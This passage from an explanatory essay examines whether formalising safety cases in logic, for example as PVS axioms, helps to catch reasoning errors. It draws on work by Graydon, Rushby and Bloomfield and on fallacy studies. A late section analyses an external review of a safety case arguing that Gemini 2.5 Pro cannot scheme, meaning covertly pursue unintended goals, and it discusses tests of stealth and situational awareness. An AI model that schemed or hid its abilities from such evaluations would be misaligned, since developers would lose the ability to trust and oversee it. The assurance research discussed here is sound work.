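| "eliminated or sufficiently mitigated" | `handles(system, h)` | Weakened at the top level; "sufficiently" becomes a number lower down |
| "integrity levels appropriate to the hazards involved" | Part of the rule for `mitigate(s, h)` | Moved, and slightly weakened |
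| "acceptably safe" | `safe(claim, system, context)` | Weakened to a bare symbol |
| "given a definition of acceptably safe" | `appropriate(claim, system, context)` | Moved into an attached document |
| "because" | `IMPLIES` | Strengthened |
| "acceptable probability in our environment" | `max_prob(catastrophic)` | Strengthened: the limit now applies everywhere |

Holloway's sentence covers only the hazards that the team identified. Read strictly, it would let a team that looked for ten minutes and found nothing truthfully say that it had eliminated every identified hazard. An axiom implying that such a system is safe would be absurd, so it makes sense that Rushby's covers all the hazards relevant to the claim. His version is easier to believe, but it requires a complete hazard list, which is harder to justify. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) reproduces a GSN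 diagram of nearly the same argument. The diagram includes the assumption "All hazards have been identified", which is absent from Holloway's prose. Whether Rushby added a claim therefore depends on whether we treat the diagram or the prose as the original.

The predicate `handles` is broader than the phrase it replaces. Holloway allows two ways of dealing with a hazard, and Rushby's axioms make each sufficient for `handles` but don't exclude others. An engineer could therefore add an axiom under which a warning label counts as handling a hazard, and PVS would use it.

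The software clause in the English version applies to all "the hazards involved". Rushby changes this requirement, perhaps reasonably, by making the clause a condition of mitigation only. A system that eliminated every hazard would therefore satisfy his top-level axiom regardless of the quality of its software.

The symbol `safe` is uninterpreted, and only one axiom mentions it. If the documents' definition of acceptable safety also required trained operators, for example, that requirement would not affect the proof unless somebody wrote another axiom.

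The translation replaces "because" with `IMPLIES`, a change that is easy to miss. `IMPLIES` allows no exceptions, so it turns a reason that Holloway offered as strong support into a guarantee. Holloway writes that safety arguments are "rarely, if ever, deductive". One of his alternative notations imitates a school geometry proof, but he deliberately uses "establish" in it instead of "prove".

A slip in Holloway's prose shows how much a translator has to interpret. One sentence says that the identified hazards have been "identified or sufficiently mitigated", where he evidently meant "eliminated". Most readers will correct this without noticing, but a word-for-word formalisation would be true of every system, because any identified hazard meets the first condition.

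No proof checker could have made these comparisons. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes an older remark by Cliff Jones, who helped create VDM, an early formal method for specifying software. Jones held that, even in theory, one can prove only that a program satisfies a formal specification, and that whether the specification does something useful is "an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument". The same limit applies to assurance arguments. To prove that Rushby's axioms are faithful to Holloway's English, we would need another formal text that stated the exact meaning of the English, and somebody would then have to compare that text with the English.

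### Vague standards

"Sufficiently mitigated" is vague, and Rushby makes it precise by setting a limit of one in a million for a catastrophic hazard. A hazard just below the limit passes and one just above it fails, although the evidence may not be good enough to tell them apart.

Some standards don't reduce to a numerical limit. Defence Standard 00-56, which Graydon quotes, requires a system to be safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". Suppose a cheap guard would halve the risk of an injury and the manufacturer leaves it out. Even if the risk is below whatever limit we chose, the manufacturer has not done what was reasonably practicable. An engineer could write `reasonably_practicable(system)` and attach a document to it, but PVS would treat it as another bare symbol, and the reviewers would still have to judge what is reasonable.

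### Lists that may be incomplete

Rushby acknowledges that some steps in a safety case range over a set that people know only imperfectly, such as the set of all hazards. The table shows several ways to write such a step. Every version also has the premise that the system manages each identified hazard, and the conclusion that it manages all hazards.

| Other premises | Does the conclusion follow? | Where the doubt is |
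|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification was adequate | No | In the step to the conclusion |
| All hazards have been identified | Yes | In the premise |
| Hazard identification was adequate; if it was adequate, all hazards have been identified | Yes | In the "if" premise |

Suppose one in twenty adequate searches misses a hazard, and in one such project the system does not manage the missed hazard. The first argument then has true premises and a false conclusion. The second has a false premise, because the team did not identify every hazard. In the third, the "if" premise is false, because the search was adequate but still missed a hazard. A proof checker would reject the first argument and accept the other two, but the system is equally dangerous whichever argument is used. The rewriting has only moved what Graydon calls "the unavoidable induction" from the inference into a premise.

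Rushby's axiom about the hazard report has the form of the third version.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the uncertainty remains but still want every reasoning step to be deductive. They argue that if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim above, then either the step is fallacious or some subclaims are missing, and the gap could conceal a safety flaw. In their method, Assurance 2.0, a step that divides a claim by hazard needs a side-claim that the team has identified all the hazards and considered them singly and in combination. The evidence for the side-claim might be that the team diligently applied a well-accepted method.

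This is a good reason to write the premise down, because a reviewer who reads "all hazards have been identified" can ask how anyone knows, whereas a reviewer of the first version has to notice that the premise is missing. But a deductive step should not in itself make anyone more confident that the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the premises of their arguments as "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain, and say the conclusion is no better than that. They also write the claims in ordinary language, so a team can make its premises explicit without formulas.

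### How much the evidence supports

The translation doesn't record how strong the evidence is, because `good_doc` is either among the axioms or not. Suppose a team has tested its software to a strict aviation criterion called MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. To save money, the team switches to branch coverage, which only requires tests to take every branch in the program. If the reviewers consider both reports good enough, the proof is the same. Bloomfield and Rushby use this example and remark that the case remains sound although we are "surely less confident" in it.

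They assess the weight of evidence separately from the logic. One of their measures, which they credit to Keynes, compares the probability of a claim *C* before and after seeing the evidence *E*:

`log( P(C given E) / P(C) )`

If evidence raises an expert's confidence in a claim from 0.5 to 0.9, it scores 0.26 (using base-10 logarithms), which Bloomfield and Rushby consider lukewarm. If the expert was already at 0.9 and stays there, the evidence scores zero because it has contributed nothing. The translation would use the same axiom, `good_doc`, in both cases.

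Graydon objects that removing a premise and rerunning the proof, as Rushby recommends, does not help when the likely error is a matter of degree, such as an error in a program's measured running time. Suppose tests indicate that a task finishes within 250 milliseconds and the deadline is 260. Removing the premise shows that the proof needs some figure for the running time, but the reviewers want to know whether the true figure could be 265.

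### Expert judgement

*Formalism and judgement in assurance cases* (Strigini, 2004) describes expert judgement as accepting a claim without a detailed argument because we trust the person who makes it. Experts may estimate one number, such as the probability of a certain kind of failure. They may also have to weigh test results, proofs and development records together to decide whether the whole system is safe enough. Often no sound science connects these kinds of evidence to safety, so experts use their judgement. If they could fully state the rules they use, the case would rest on those rules rather than on their judgement.

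Strigini accepts that some judgement is necessary. If people couldn't trust themselves to check very simple statements, every argument would need another argument behind it. He wants assurance cases to shift judgement towards questions on which we have reason to trust it, but he doubts that they do so effectively. Psychologists have documented many errors in how people reason about probability, even people trained in it. Before relying on an expert, he would like to see relevant experience and a record of accurate judgements in similar circumstances, and assurance cases seldom include either.

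Rushby's division of labour looks less attractive in this light because, although it gives experts more time for the hard questions, it doesn't make their answers more reliable. An engineer could add formulas about each reviewer's past accuracy, but someone would first have to collect the data.

### Context in GSN

A claim of safety usually depends on where and how people will use the system. GSN has a separate box for context, and a translator has to decide what such a box means. In his 2014 paper, Graydon examines one from the diagram of the control system. It contains the words "Control System Definition" and points to the claim that the system is acceptably safe to operate. He considers three readings:

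- **The system in operation matches the definition in the document.** This is a claim, and if it is false the argument fails. A translator would write an axiom.
- **The document identifies the system that the argument is about.** This fixes the meaning of a name and cannot be true or false. A translator would attach the document to the constant `system`.
- **The reader can look up details in the document.** This might affect the argument in any number of ways, and a translator would have nothing definite to write.

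The community standard for GSN excludes the first reading, because it forbids using context to support the validity of a claim. But Hawkins and colleagues, who proposed a new structure for safety arguments in 2011, want the context to be "true". In their example, an insulin pump is safe because its makers have mitigated five risks, such as infection and electric shock. A list of credible hazards appears as context. The argument fails if the list is incomplete, but the list's completeness is not among the claims beneath the conclusion.

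Graydon imagines two people reviewing different parts of such a case. One takes the box to mean only "this is what we mean by the hazard list" and sees nothing to check. The other takes it as a claim that the list is complete and assumes the first reviewer has checked this claim. The system could then go into service with a significant hazard that nobody has dealt with.

Graydon proposes that a context box should only explain a term. In his version of the example, "routine use" means use according to the user's guide to treat the conditions in certain guidelines, and readers should judge the argument as if the longer phrase replaced the shorter one. The completeness of the hazard log becomes a separate claim with its own support. This version would be much easier to translate, since each context box becomes a definition and each claim becomes a formula. Graydon found no example that his rule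 could not accommodate, but he notes that very few examples have been published.

Rushby's formulas omit the context from some claims that depend on it. In GSN, the context of a claim also applies to everything beneath it. The formulas `safe(claim, system, context)` and `allhazards(claim, system, context)` include the context, but `handles(system, h)` does not. Suppose the owners move the control system from a mild climate to the Arctic, and a new hazard analysis finds the same three hazards. PVS would still accept the old proof that the system handles H2, even if the fault tree analysis had assumed that the equipment would never freeze. Adding `context` to `handles` and to the formulas beneath it would fix this, but PVS would not detect the omission.

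### Conclusions that new information can overturn

In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If an accident reveals a fourth hazard and engineers add that fact to Rushby's axioms, PVS can still prove `safe`, even though the axioms now contradict one another. To withdraw the conclusion, somebody has to find the faulty axiom and delete or change it.

In a non-monotonic logic, new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. An engineer could write a rule such as "if the search was adequate and the system handles every hazard on the list, conclude that the system is safe unless something shows otherwise". Such a rule is closer to Holloway's "because" than `IMPLIES` is. Graydon's survey includes one proposal that uses such a logic, a tool that Tolchinsky and colleagues designed to help people decide on actions such as transplanting a particular organ into a particular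 patient. The argument changes as details about the donor and the patient come in. Tolchinsky and colleagues did not relate their work to safety cases for engineered systems.

These logics make it easier to withdraw a conclusion, but the conclusion stands until somebody supplies an exception, and nobody can supply one for a hazard they don't know about. Concluding that a nuclear plant is safe until we hear otherwise also seems risky. Reviewers would still have to decide whether the support for the conclusion was strong enough. Rushby wrote in 2015 that there was no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess inductive arguments.

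Bloomfield and Rushby considered non-monotonic logic and decided against it. They see it as a way to work out what we can conclude when premises conflict or have exceptions, but they wanted to know which parts of a case are in dispute. In their tool, a reviewer can attach a defeater to any part of the argument. The affected claim and those that depend on it then become "unsupported" until the developers refute the defeater or revise the argument. The tool does not mark these claims as false. In the cyberattack example, the doubt about the emergency protocol would leave the 7-day claim unsupported, but the company might still meet the deadline.

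### Probabilities on the premises

In his 2010 paper, Rushby suggests attaching probabilities to premises that people don't fully believe. He considers this straightforward for systems designed to survive the failure of some components. Engineers prove that the system works if no more than a given number of components fail, and only in specified ways. They then estimate the probability that these assumptions hold. Other arguments are harder to handle this way, mainly because their premises may not be independent.

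Bloomfield and Rushby offer two ways to calculate confidence in an argument's conclusion. If we are 95 per cent confident that the hazard list is complete and 99 per cent confident that the system handles each of three hazards, multiplying the four figures gives about 92.2 per cent. The more cautious method adds up the doubts, 5 + 1 + 1 + 1, which leaves at least 92 per cent. If we delete the part about H3, the product rises to 93.1 per cent, although the argument has become worse. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this problem and reply that the remaining premises no longer entail the conclusion, so the argument's authors would have to repair the logic and reconsider the figures. They calculate probabilities only after people have judged the argument sound, and mainly to compare arguments, since the absolute values "carry little significance".

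Graydon and Holloway studied twelve earlier methods for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments and found that small changes to the original examples could produce implausible results. In *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) attribute part of the problem to missing definitions. None of the twelve methods defined what it means for a claim to be true, for a conclusion to follow, or for context to limit a claim, so experts supplied their own definitions and their figures were not comparable. Some methods also needed the probability that a conclusion is true when one of its premises is false, which is very hard to estimate. Those methods could give high confidence in a conclusion even when everyone knew that a crucial premise was false.

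Nešić and colleagues calculate a lower limit that avoids this last problem, and report that their method gives sensible results on the examples that had caused trouble. To define their terms, they assume that formulas could represent any safety case. They don't expect engineers to write these formulas, which only stand in for the English in the mathematics. Probabilities can restore some of the degrees of support that `good_doc` leaves out, but we still need to know what "safe" or "routine use" means before we can say how likely a claim that uses those words is to be true.

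### Being forced to be precise

Another reply is that the original argument was often unclear, and that having to choose a meaning is useful. Rushby writes that many systems meant to survive component failures fail because their components fail in ways the designers had not assumed. Informal arguments can leave assumptions about how components fail vague and their probabilities optimistic. A proof requires the engineers to state these assumptions exactly, so everyone can see which failures the system does not tolerate.

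Haley and colleagues make a similar case for security. Their method, as Graydon describes it, has an outer argument in formal logic and inner arguments in structured English. In one example, a premise of the outer argument is that anyone who presents credentials from the human resources department is a member of that department. The inner argument defends this premise by relying on the honesty of the administrators who issue credentials, and it records the objection that a member of the department might be dishonest. Haley and colleagues say that building the formal part first reveals which facts are critical. Some of their industrial partners saw no use for the formal part and wanted to go straight to the English. They replied that the outer argument supplies the assumptions for the inner ones to test, but Graydon points out that they never explain why the outer argument has to be formal.

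Precision can also help without symbols. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how American statisticians in the Second World War had to advise on where to add armour to aircraft. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour protecting the fuselage. But all these planes had survived, so a plane could probably survive heavy damage to its fuselage, and planes with heavy damage to their engines had probably not come back. Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were no holes. Writing "the fuselage has more damage than the engine" and "armour on the fuselage will save more planes" as separate claims in English is enough to show that something has to connect them. If a translator had simply joined them with `IMPLIES`, a proof checker would have accepted the mistake.

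Strigini supports the argument from precision from his own experience. He and his colleagues used Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of uncertain statements with tables showing how the probability of each statement depends on others. He found that small networks helped him and others clarify and correct their reasoning, and that people often created a sound argument while describing it formally.

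He also found that people misread the notation, thinking they understood a diagram when they had mistaken its formal meaning. They built models too complex to check, and dividing a model into manageable parts could introduce assumptions that nobody intended. Results affected people's decisions even when they knew the results were untrustworthy. His colleagues worked on ways to show experts the same model from different angles, including consequences they might not have foreseen. An expert who disagreed with one of those consequences would have to change the model or reconsider the belief behind it.

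## Which errors a proof checker finds, and whether they occur

A fallacy is a flawed pattern of reasoning. A formal fallacy is visible in an argument's form alone, so we could still find it after replacing every name and predicate with a meaningless symbol. An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean. A proof checker works only on form, so it can find formal fallacies but not informal ones. Graydon asks whether real safety arguments contain enough formal fallacies to make the checking worthwhile.

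### Eight formal fallacies

Graydon takes a list of eight formal fallacies from a textbook by T. E. Damer. The table gives an example of each, with the result a proof checker would return when checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

| Fallacy | Example | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Denying the antecedent | If a test fails, the software has a fault. No test failed, so the software has no fault. | No |
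| Affirming the consequent | If the pump fails, the pressure drops. The pressure dropped, so the pump failed. | No |
| False conversion | Every certified pump has an alarm, so every pump with an alarm is certified. | No |
| Undistributed middle term | Every certified pump has an alarm. Every imported pump has an alarm. So every imported pump is certified. | No |
| Illicit distribution of an end term | Every pump is a machine. No valve is a pump. So no valve is a machine. | No |
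| Contradiction between premise and conclusion | No aircraft is free of risk, so this aircraft is free of risk. | No, unless the premises also contradict one another |
| Incompatible premises | There are exactly three hazards. There are exactly four hazards. So the system is safe. | Yes |
| Begging the question | The system is safe, so the system is safe. | Yes |

The example about software tests is tempting because passing tests are evidence of good software, although they don't prove it has no faults.

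The last two arguments pass because they are logically valid. An engineer can often spot a circular argument in the list of axioms that PVS prints after a proof, since the conclusion will be on the list. The circularity is harder to spot if the same claim appears under two names, such as `safe` and `risk_acceptable`, with an axiom linking them.

Arguing from ignorance is an informal fallacy in which someone concludes that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false. Graydon points out that it closely resembles good reasoning. A householder who looks inside her garage and sees no car can reasonably conclude that there is no car. An engineer who concludes that there are no more hazards because nobody has reported any is making an argument of the same form, but without having looked. To tell these arguments apart, we have to judge how good the search was.

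### Desert Bank

Equivocation is an informal fallacy in which one word is used in two senses. Graydon uses three lines of Prolog about a fictional business called Desert Bank to show how equivocation can pass a machine check. Prolog is a programming language in which the computer answers questions by reasoning from the facts and rules that make up a program.

- `is_a(desert_bank, bank).` means that Desert Bank is a bank.
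- `adjacent(bank, river).` means that banks are next to rivers.
- `adjacent(X, Y) :- is_a(X, Z), adjacent(Z, Y).` is a rule, which means that X is next to Y if X is a Z and Z is next to Y.

In the rule, `:-` means "if", the comma between the two conditions means "and", and the capital letters can stand for anything. We then ask whether `adjacent(desert_bank, river)` is true.

1. Prolog looks for a fact that matches the question. The second line is about `bank` and not `desert_bank`, so it doesn't match.
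2. Prolog tries the rule, with `desert_bank` as X and `river` as Y. It now needs a Z such that Desert Bank is a Z and Z is next to a river.
3. The first line supplies `bank` as Z.
4. The second line confirms that `bank` is next to `river`, so Prolog answers yes.

The answer is wrong because the first line is about a financial institution and the second is about the side of a river. Each line is true by itself, but no single meaning of `bank` makes both true, so the argument is valid but unsound. If the program used `financial_bank` in the first line and `river_bank` in the second, Prolog would find no suitable Z. A sorted logic could also block the proof, but only if somebody had declared institutions and landforms as separate sorts, and anyone who thought to do that would probably have noticed the ambiguity already.

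The change in a word's meaning is easy to spot in the Desert Bank example. It is harder to spot in a safety case, where "failure" might mean the loss of one component in one report and the loss of the whole function in another report hundreds of pages later.

The example also shows that reviewers can miss an error if they check each axiom separately. Rushby thinks a valuable benefit of machine-checked reasoning is that reviewers can concentrate on each assumption "in isolation", but reviewers who did this with Desert Bank could approve all three lines. Graydon gives a more realistic case, in which a premise states how long a software task takes to run, but the time was measured on the false assumption that nothing ever interrupts the task. The premise may be harmless if a later step adds time for interruptions, but dangerous if the next step compares the figure directly with a deadline. Reviewers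 can't tell which until they see how the argument uses the premise.

### Bad axioms and contradictory axioms

An engineer can also write a bad inference straight into an axiom. Graydon gives this example:

`code_reviewed AND unit_tests_passed IMPLIES meets_deadlines`

Code review and unit tests, which run small pieces of a program separately, don't normally show how long the finished program takes on the real hardware. But given the premises that the code was reviewed, that the tests passed, and that these together imply `meets_deadlines`, a proof checker will derive `meets_deadlines` by modus ponens.

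Without this axiom, the checker would report that the conclusion doesn't follow. The engineer could then measure the running times or just add the axiom, and the proof would succeed either way. To catch the error, somebody who understands software has to find the axiom in the list that PVS prints and object to it.

A machine is much better suited to finding contradictory axioms. We can prove anything from such axioms, as we could from the two conflicting hazard lists earlier. If the axioms include both "the valve is closed" and "the valve is not closed", for example, we can prove any claim in only two steps.

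1. The valve is closed, so "the valve is closed or the system is safe" is true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part.
2. The valve is not closed, so the other part must be the true one, and the system is safe.

The same steps would prove that the system is unsafe, or that it is made of cheese.

To find a contradiction, an engineer leaves out the conclusion and uses a solver to check whether all the axioms can be true together. If they can't, the solver can often narrow down the source of the conflict. Yices, the solver that PVS uses, can return an "unsat core", a set of formulas that already conflict with one another. Rushby could see by inspection that the axioms of his small hazard argument were consistent, but he wants this check to be automatic in larger cases. The check must also be repeated when a reviewer switches a premise on or off, since that changes which axioms are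 included.

A solver finds only the contradictions that the axioms express. The formulas `mild_climate_only(system)` and `installed_in_arctic(system)` are logically consistent until somebody adds an axiom that the Arctic does not have a mild climate.

### Fallacies in three published safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) looked for faulty reasoning in real safety cases. They found eight publicly available cases and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow.

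- **Vertical separation of aircraft.** European air traffic authorities planned to reduce the minimum vertical distance between aircraft so that more could fly. The reviewers read nine pages of GSN diagrams.
- **Radioactive waste.** A Swiss proposal would store waste in a geological formation called the Opalinus Clay. The case, 22 pages of bulleted prose, argues that the clay is stable enough to meet the safety requirements for at least ten million years.
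- **The whole of European airspace.** This was a preliminary study of whether a single safety case could cover all of it. The reviewers read the main GSN diagrams, which took up two pages.

Two members of the team read each case independently and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty. They then agreed on a combined list, which has 29 entries for vertical separation, 2 for the waste store and 14 for the whole airspace. The table gives the totals and ways each kind of fallacy could survive translation into logic, adapted from Graydon.

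| Fallacy | Count | What is wrong | How it could survive in a formal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | The premises are not appropriate to the claim | An axiom asserts that the claim follows from them |
| Fallacious use of language | 10 | The wording is ambiguous | The English explanation of a symbol is ambiguous |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 | The case lacks evidence that the claim needs | An axiom asserts that the other evidence is enough |
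| Red herring | 5 | Irrelevant material distracts the reader | An axiom makes the irrelevant material count, or a symbol has a misleading name |
| Hasty inductive generalisation | 4 | A few examples support a claim about everything | An axiom states the generalisation as a rule |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | The evidence supports some other claim | An axiom ties the evidence to the wrong claim |
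| Fallacy of composition | 2 | The parts have a property, so the whole must have it | An axiom ignores how the parts interact |

The vertical separation case contains a clear example of irrelevant premises. Its claim that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crew training is valid rests on four premises. Three are only statements that somebody has specified some aspect of the training, and a completely specified training programme can still be bad.

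The whole-airspace study has an example of fallacious composition. One of its arguments divides the airspace into regions, and neither of them considers what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next region. In logic, the step from the regions to the whole could be this axiom:

`(FORALL r IN regions: safe(r)) IMPLIES safe(airspace)`

A proof checker would accept it.

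The seven kinds of fallacy in the study are not the sort that a proof checker detects. Graydon concludes that none of them is strictly formal, and that it is unclear whether formalisation would help anyone find or avoid them. He is criticising a paper in which Sokolsky, Lee and Heimdahl cited the study as evidence that logical fallacies are common in assurance cases and said that formalisation could capture them.

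This classification seems right, but it may understate the benefit of attempting a proof. A checker could not derive "the training design is valid" from "the training has a specification" unless somebody wrote an axiom connecting them. Having to write such an implausible axiom might make an engineer question it. Graydon accepts that formalisation might force people to assert these links, but stresses that it cannot validate them. We don't know how often engineers would notice the problem rather than add the axiom to make the proof succeed. Writing out side-claims in English could prompt the same doubts.

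Fifteen of the 16 entries for wrong reasons concern a single inference that the vertical separation case uses repeatedly. If we count that inference once, the total for all three cases falls from 45 to 31. A formal version could state such an inference as one general axiom, which reviewers would have to judge only once.

The two reviewers often disagreed. Reviewer A marked 27 of the 45 entries and reviewer B marked 26, but only 8 were marked by both, partly because A stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times. Counting that inference once leaves 31 problems, and both reviewers found only 5 of them. In the vertical separation case, each found two examples of ambiguous language, with no overlap. In the waste case, A found three fallacies and B found nothing. The reviewers later agreed that one of the three, an argument from ignorance, was not a fallacy.

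After their review, Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of 33 fallacies for safety engineers to watch for. They left out formal fallacies, reasoning that these are unlikely in safety arguments because a machine can check purely deductive arguments. This reason is weak if hardly anyone runs the check. However, during the earlier review, the reviewers had drawn on the standard fallacies in the philosophical literature, so they could have recorded a formal one. Their results are therefore some evidence that formal fallacies are rare, but the sample is 33 pages from three cases, two of them preliminary.

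### Making a sound case slightly unsound

Rushby interprets the same study differently, taking the disagreement between the reviewers as a sign that human review is "not particularly reliable" for these arguments. He adds that a real assurance case typically runs to thousands of pages. Graydon replies that the study shows people overlooking informal fallacies. The value of a proof checker depends on how well people spot formal fallacies, which is unknown.

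Rushby expressed his doubts about human reviewers by imagining a slight change to a sound case. We can make such changes to his own formulas for the hazard argument and see what PVS would do.

| Change | Does the proof still succeed? |
|---|---|
| Reverse the rule that mitigating a hazard counts as handling it | No |
| Delete the axiom that gives the fault tree result for H2 | No |
| Raise the limit for catastrophic hazards from one in a million to one in a thousand | Yes |
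| Delete H3 from the list of all hazards | Yes |
| Misplace a bracket in the top-level axiom, so that handling any one hazard makes the system safe | Yes |

A tired reviewer could miss any of these errors in a case of several thousand pages. PVS would catch the first two, which make the reasoning invalid. The others leave the reasoning valid but make an axiom false. PVS accepts the misplaced bracket, even though it is a purely formal error, because it is part of an axiom. The best chance of finding it by machine would be to ask PVS to prove something that should not follow, such as that the system is safe when it handles only H1.

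Rushby also writes that a prover has repeatedly "humbled" him by exposing flaws in arguments he had considered either cast iron or obvious. This is good evidence that experts overlook formal errors in their own work. But his experience comes from formal verification, and he expects the individual steps in safety arguments to be simpler, although a very large case has many more steps where a mistake could occur.

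He thinks the value of formal checking depends on whether unsound reasoning is a significant hazard in real safety cases, and he says he doesn't know whether it is. He says the most important task for the future is to run experiments to find out whether formalisation helps.

### Evidence in the twenty proposals

Graydon's survey shows how little of this evidence existed by 2015. He searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Springer Link and Google Scholar for "formal safety argument" and "formal security argument". Springer Link alone returned 40,283 results for the second phrase. When a search returned too many results to read, he looked at the first sixty. He narrowed the results to 72 papers by title and abstract, then to twenty by reading the full texts. He selected the papers alone and may have missed some proposals, but he wanted to identify the kinds that existed rather than count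 them.

The papers claim a variety of benefits.

- **Finding inconsistencies.** Forder suggested in 1992 that software could detect contradictions within arguments, within models of the system, and between the two.
- **Searching a case.** Denney, Naylor and Pai proposed adding machine-readable labels to GSN diagrams. An engineer could then ask to see only the hazards that are both remote and catastrophic. They gave an example of such a query but did not show that it was worth the cost of adding the labels, compared with an ordinary text search.
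- **Filling in templates correctly.** Matsuno and Taguchi wanted software to stop an engineer from entering "Railway hazards" where a template asks for the name of a system. They gave no evidence that engineers often make such mistakes.
- **Making proofs readable.** Basir, Denney and Fischer turned machine-generated proofs into GSN diagrams. They conceded that a straightforward conversion usually contains too much detail.
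- **Helping experts in the field.** Yu and colleagues said that their mix of formal and informal arguments was helpful to domain experts, but described the supporting case study too briefly for a reader to assess it.

Eleven of the twenty papers proposed putting some or all of an argument's content into symbolic, deductive logic. Only Sokolsky and colleagues tried to show that the errors a machine could catch actually occur. Six papers claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusions, but none offered substantial evidence. According to Graydon, only Rushby acknowledges that the benefits are a hypothesis that needs testing.

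Formalisation may still have benefits that nobody has measured. But it could also do harm if some people find formal arguments harder to understand, because their misunderstandings might cause more safety errors than the checker prevents. Graydon therefore proposed measuring five things.

1. **Finding formal fallacies automatically.** One group of volunteers would review an argument for informal fallacies only, and another for both kinds. The difference in time would show how much effort a checker could save, and the formal fallacies that people missed would show how much it could add.
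2. **The effort of formalisation.** Researchers would time volunteers as they translated an argument, allowing for practice and for previous training in formal methods.
3. **The loss of readers.** Managers, mechanical engineers, safety assessors and others would read formal and informal versions, and researchers would compare their speed and comprehension.
4. **Filling in templates.** One group would use a tool that checks the entries, and another would fill in and review informal templates by hand. Researchers would compare the number of defects.
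5. **Judging whether evidence is good enough.** Researchers would measure how long assessors took with each version and how far they agreed. Agreement would not prove them right, but if their answers differed widely, at least some would have to be wrong.

The first experiment matters most to the case for proof checkers, because it would test both Rushby's doubts about reviewers and Greenwell's assumption that formal fallacies are unlikely. To make it realistic, the researchers would also need to know roughly how often such fallacies occur in practice, since a checker that finds every planted error is of little use if engineers rarely make that error. People review safety arguments by hand and the expertise is expensive, which Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, give as a practical motive for this kind of work.

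### A safety case for an AI model

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) provides another set of errors to sort. It reviews a published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model from Google DeepMind. The safety case is an argument that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

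Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. They used Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield developed with Rushby. Everyone first read the case independently and wrote down their doubts. These notes already contained many of the concerns that the team later developed in detail. To check logical validity, two members took separate branches of the argument, considered every element, and then criticised each other's work. They recorded their objections as defeaters and attached them to the relevant parts of the diagram. Human readers did the checking, and the paper doesn't mention a proof checker.

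The main argument is short. It says that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of itself and its surroundings. It then says that the model lacks at least one of them. In symbols, with `severe_harm` meaning that the model could cause severe harm, the premises are:

```
severe_harm IMPLIES (stealth AND awareness)
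NOT stealth OR NOT awareness
```

It follows that `severe_harm` is false. If it were true, the model would have both abilities, which the second premise rules out. A proof checker would therefore accept the main step. The table sorts some of the problems the reviewers found elsewhere in the case or in its premises.

| Problem | Could a proof checker find it? |
|---|---|
| Steps lack side-claims explaining why the subclaims are enough | Yes, where the claim doesn't follow from the subclaims alone |
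| The top-level claim covers all severe harm, but the argument only covers harm through scheming | Only if the translator uses different symbols for the two |
| The stealth tests mainly examine the base model, but the claim is about the model as deployed | Only if the translator gives the two different names |
| "Severe harm" has no precise definition | No, because the symbol can remain uninterpreted |
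| The pass mark for the situational awareness tests is arbitrary and may be too low | No, because the checker would use whatever number it was given |
| The human results used for comparison are few and noisy | No |
| The cited papers do not show that experts agree on how much situational awareness is necessary | No, because somebody has to read the papers |
| Severe harm may not require both abilities | No, because this disputes a premise |

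The problem with the top-level claim resembles the one in Desert Bank. The proof succeeds if a translator writes `severe_harm` throughout, but the checker will report a gap if the translator writes `harm_by_scheming` in the argument and `severe_harm` in the conclusion. The checker can therefore find the error only if the translator notices the difference or copies the wording carefully enough to preserve it.

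The published list from the validity check contains 20 defeaters, 10 of which Google DeepMind had already noted. Only the two about mismatched scope, concerning the top-level claim and the base model, look like errors that a proof checker could find. The other 18 are doubts about whether a premise is true or how well the evidence supports it. Logicians would not normally call these questions of validity. The proportion might differ in a longer argument. Nobody planted errors in this one, so we can't tell whether the reviewers missed any formal fallacies.

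A checker could be more useful when the developers revise the argument. Two of the defeaters say that a model with only one of the abilities could still cause severe harm. Suppose the developers accept this and weaken the first premise:

`severe_harm IMPLIES (stealth OR awareness)`

The old evidence is no longer enough to prove the conclusion. A solver would return a counterexample, consistent with both premises, in which the model has stealth but lacks situational awareness and can still cause severe harm. To restore the proof, the developers would have to show that the model lacks both abilities, as the reviewers recommended. The reviewers had to question the original premise themselves, but a solver could then have identified which conclusions no longer followed.

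## Whether readers can follow and judge a formal argument

Suppose a plant's safety case assumes that operators test a pressure sensor every month. In the English version, this assumption is a sentence under the claim about overpressure. In the formal version, it is the axiom `test_interval(sensor) <= 31`, in a file of several thousand formulas. A manager who wants to test the sensor only once a quarter checks the case to see whether she can. If she can't read the file, she may go ahead anyway. The proof would still succeed, because nobody has changed the axiom, but the axiom would now be false.

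Graydon worries about readers like this manager. Software engineers learn symbolic logic at university, but managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may not have studied it, and they all have to act on the case. If their misunderstandings cause more safety errors than the proof checker removes, formalisation makes the system less safe. The objection is weaker if the English version stays in use, since the manager can read that instead, but then somebody has to keep the two versions consistent.

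### What supporters of formalisation conceded

Some proponents of formal arguments saw this problem. Brunel and Cazin, who wrote the drone's safety claims in temporal logic, thought presentation should be a major concern. Their ultimate aim, quoted by Graydon, was "to convince, not a specialist of temporal logic, but a certification authority instead". They also claimed to have addressed the need for a clear argument, but Graydon found no evidence in their paper that anyone considered it clear.

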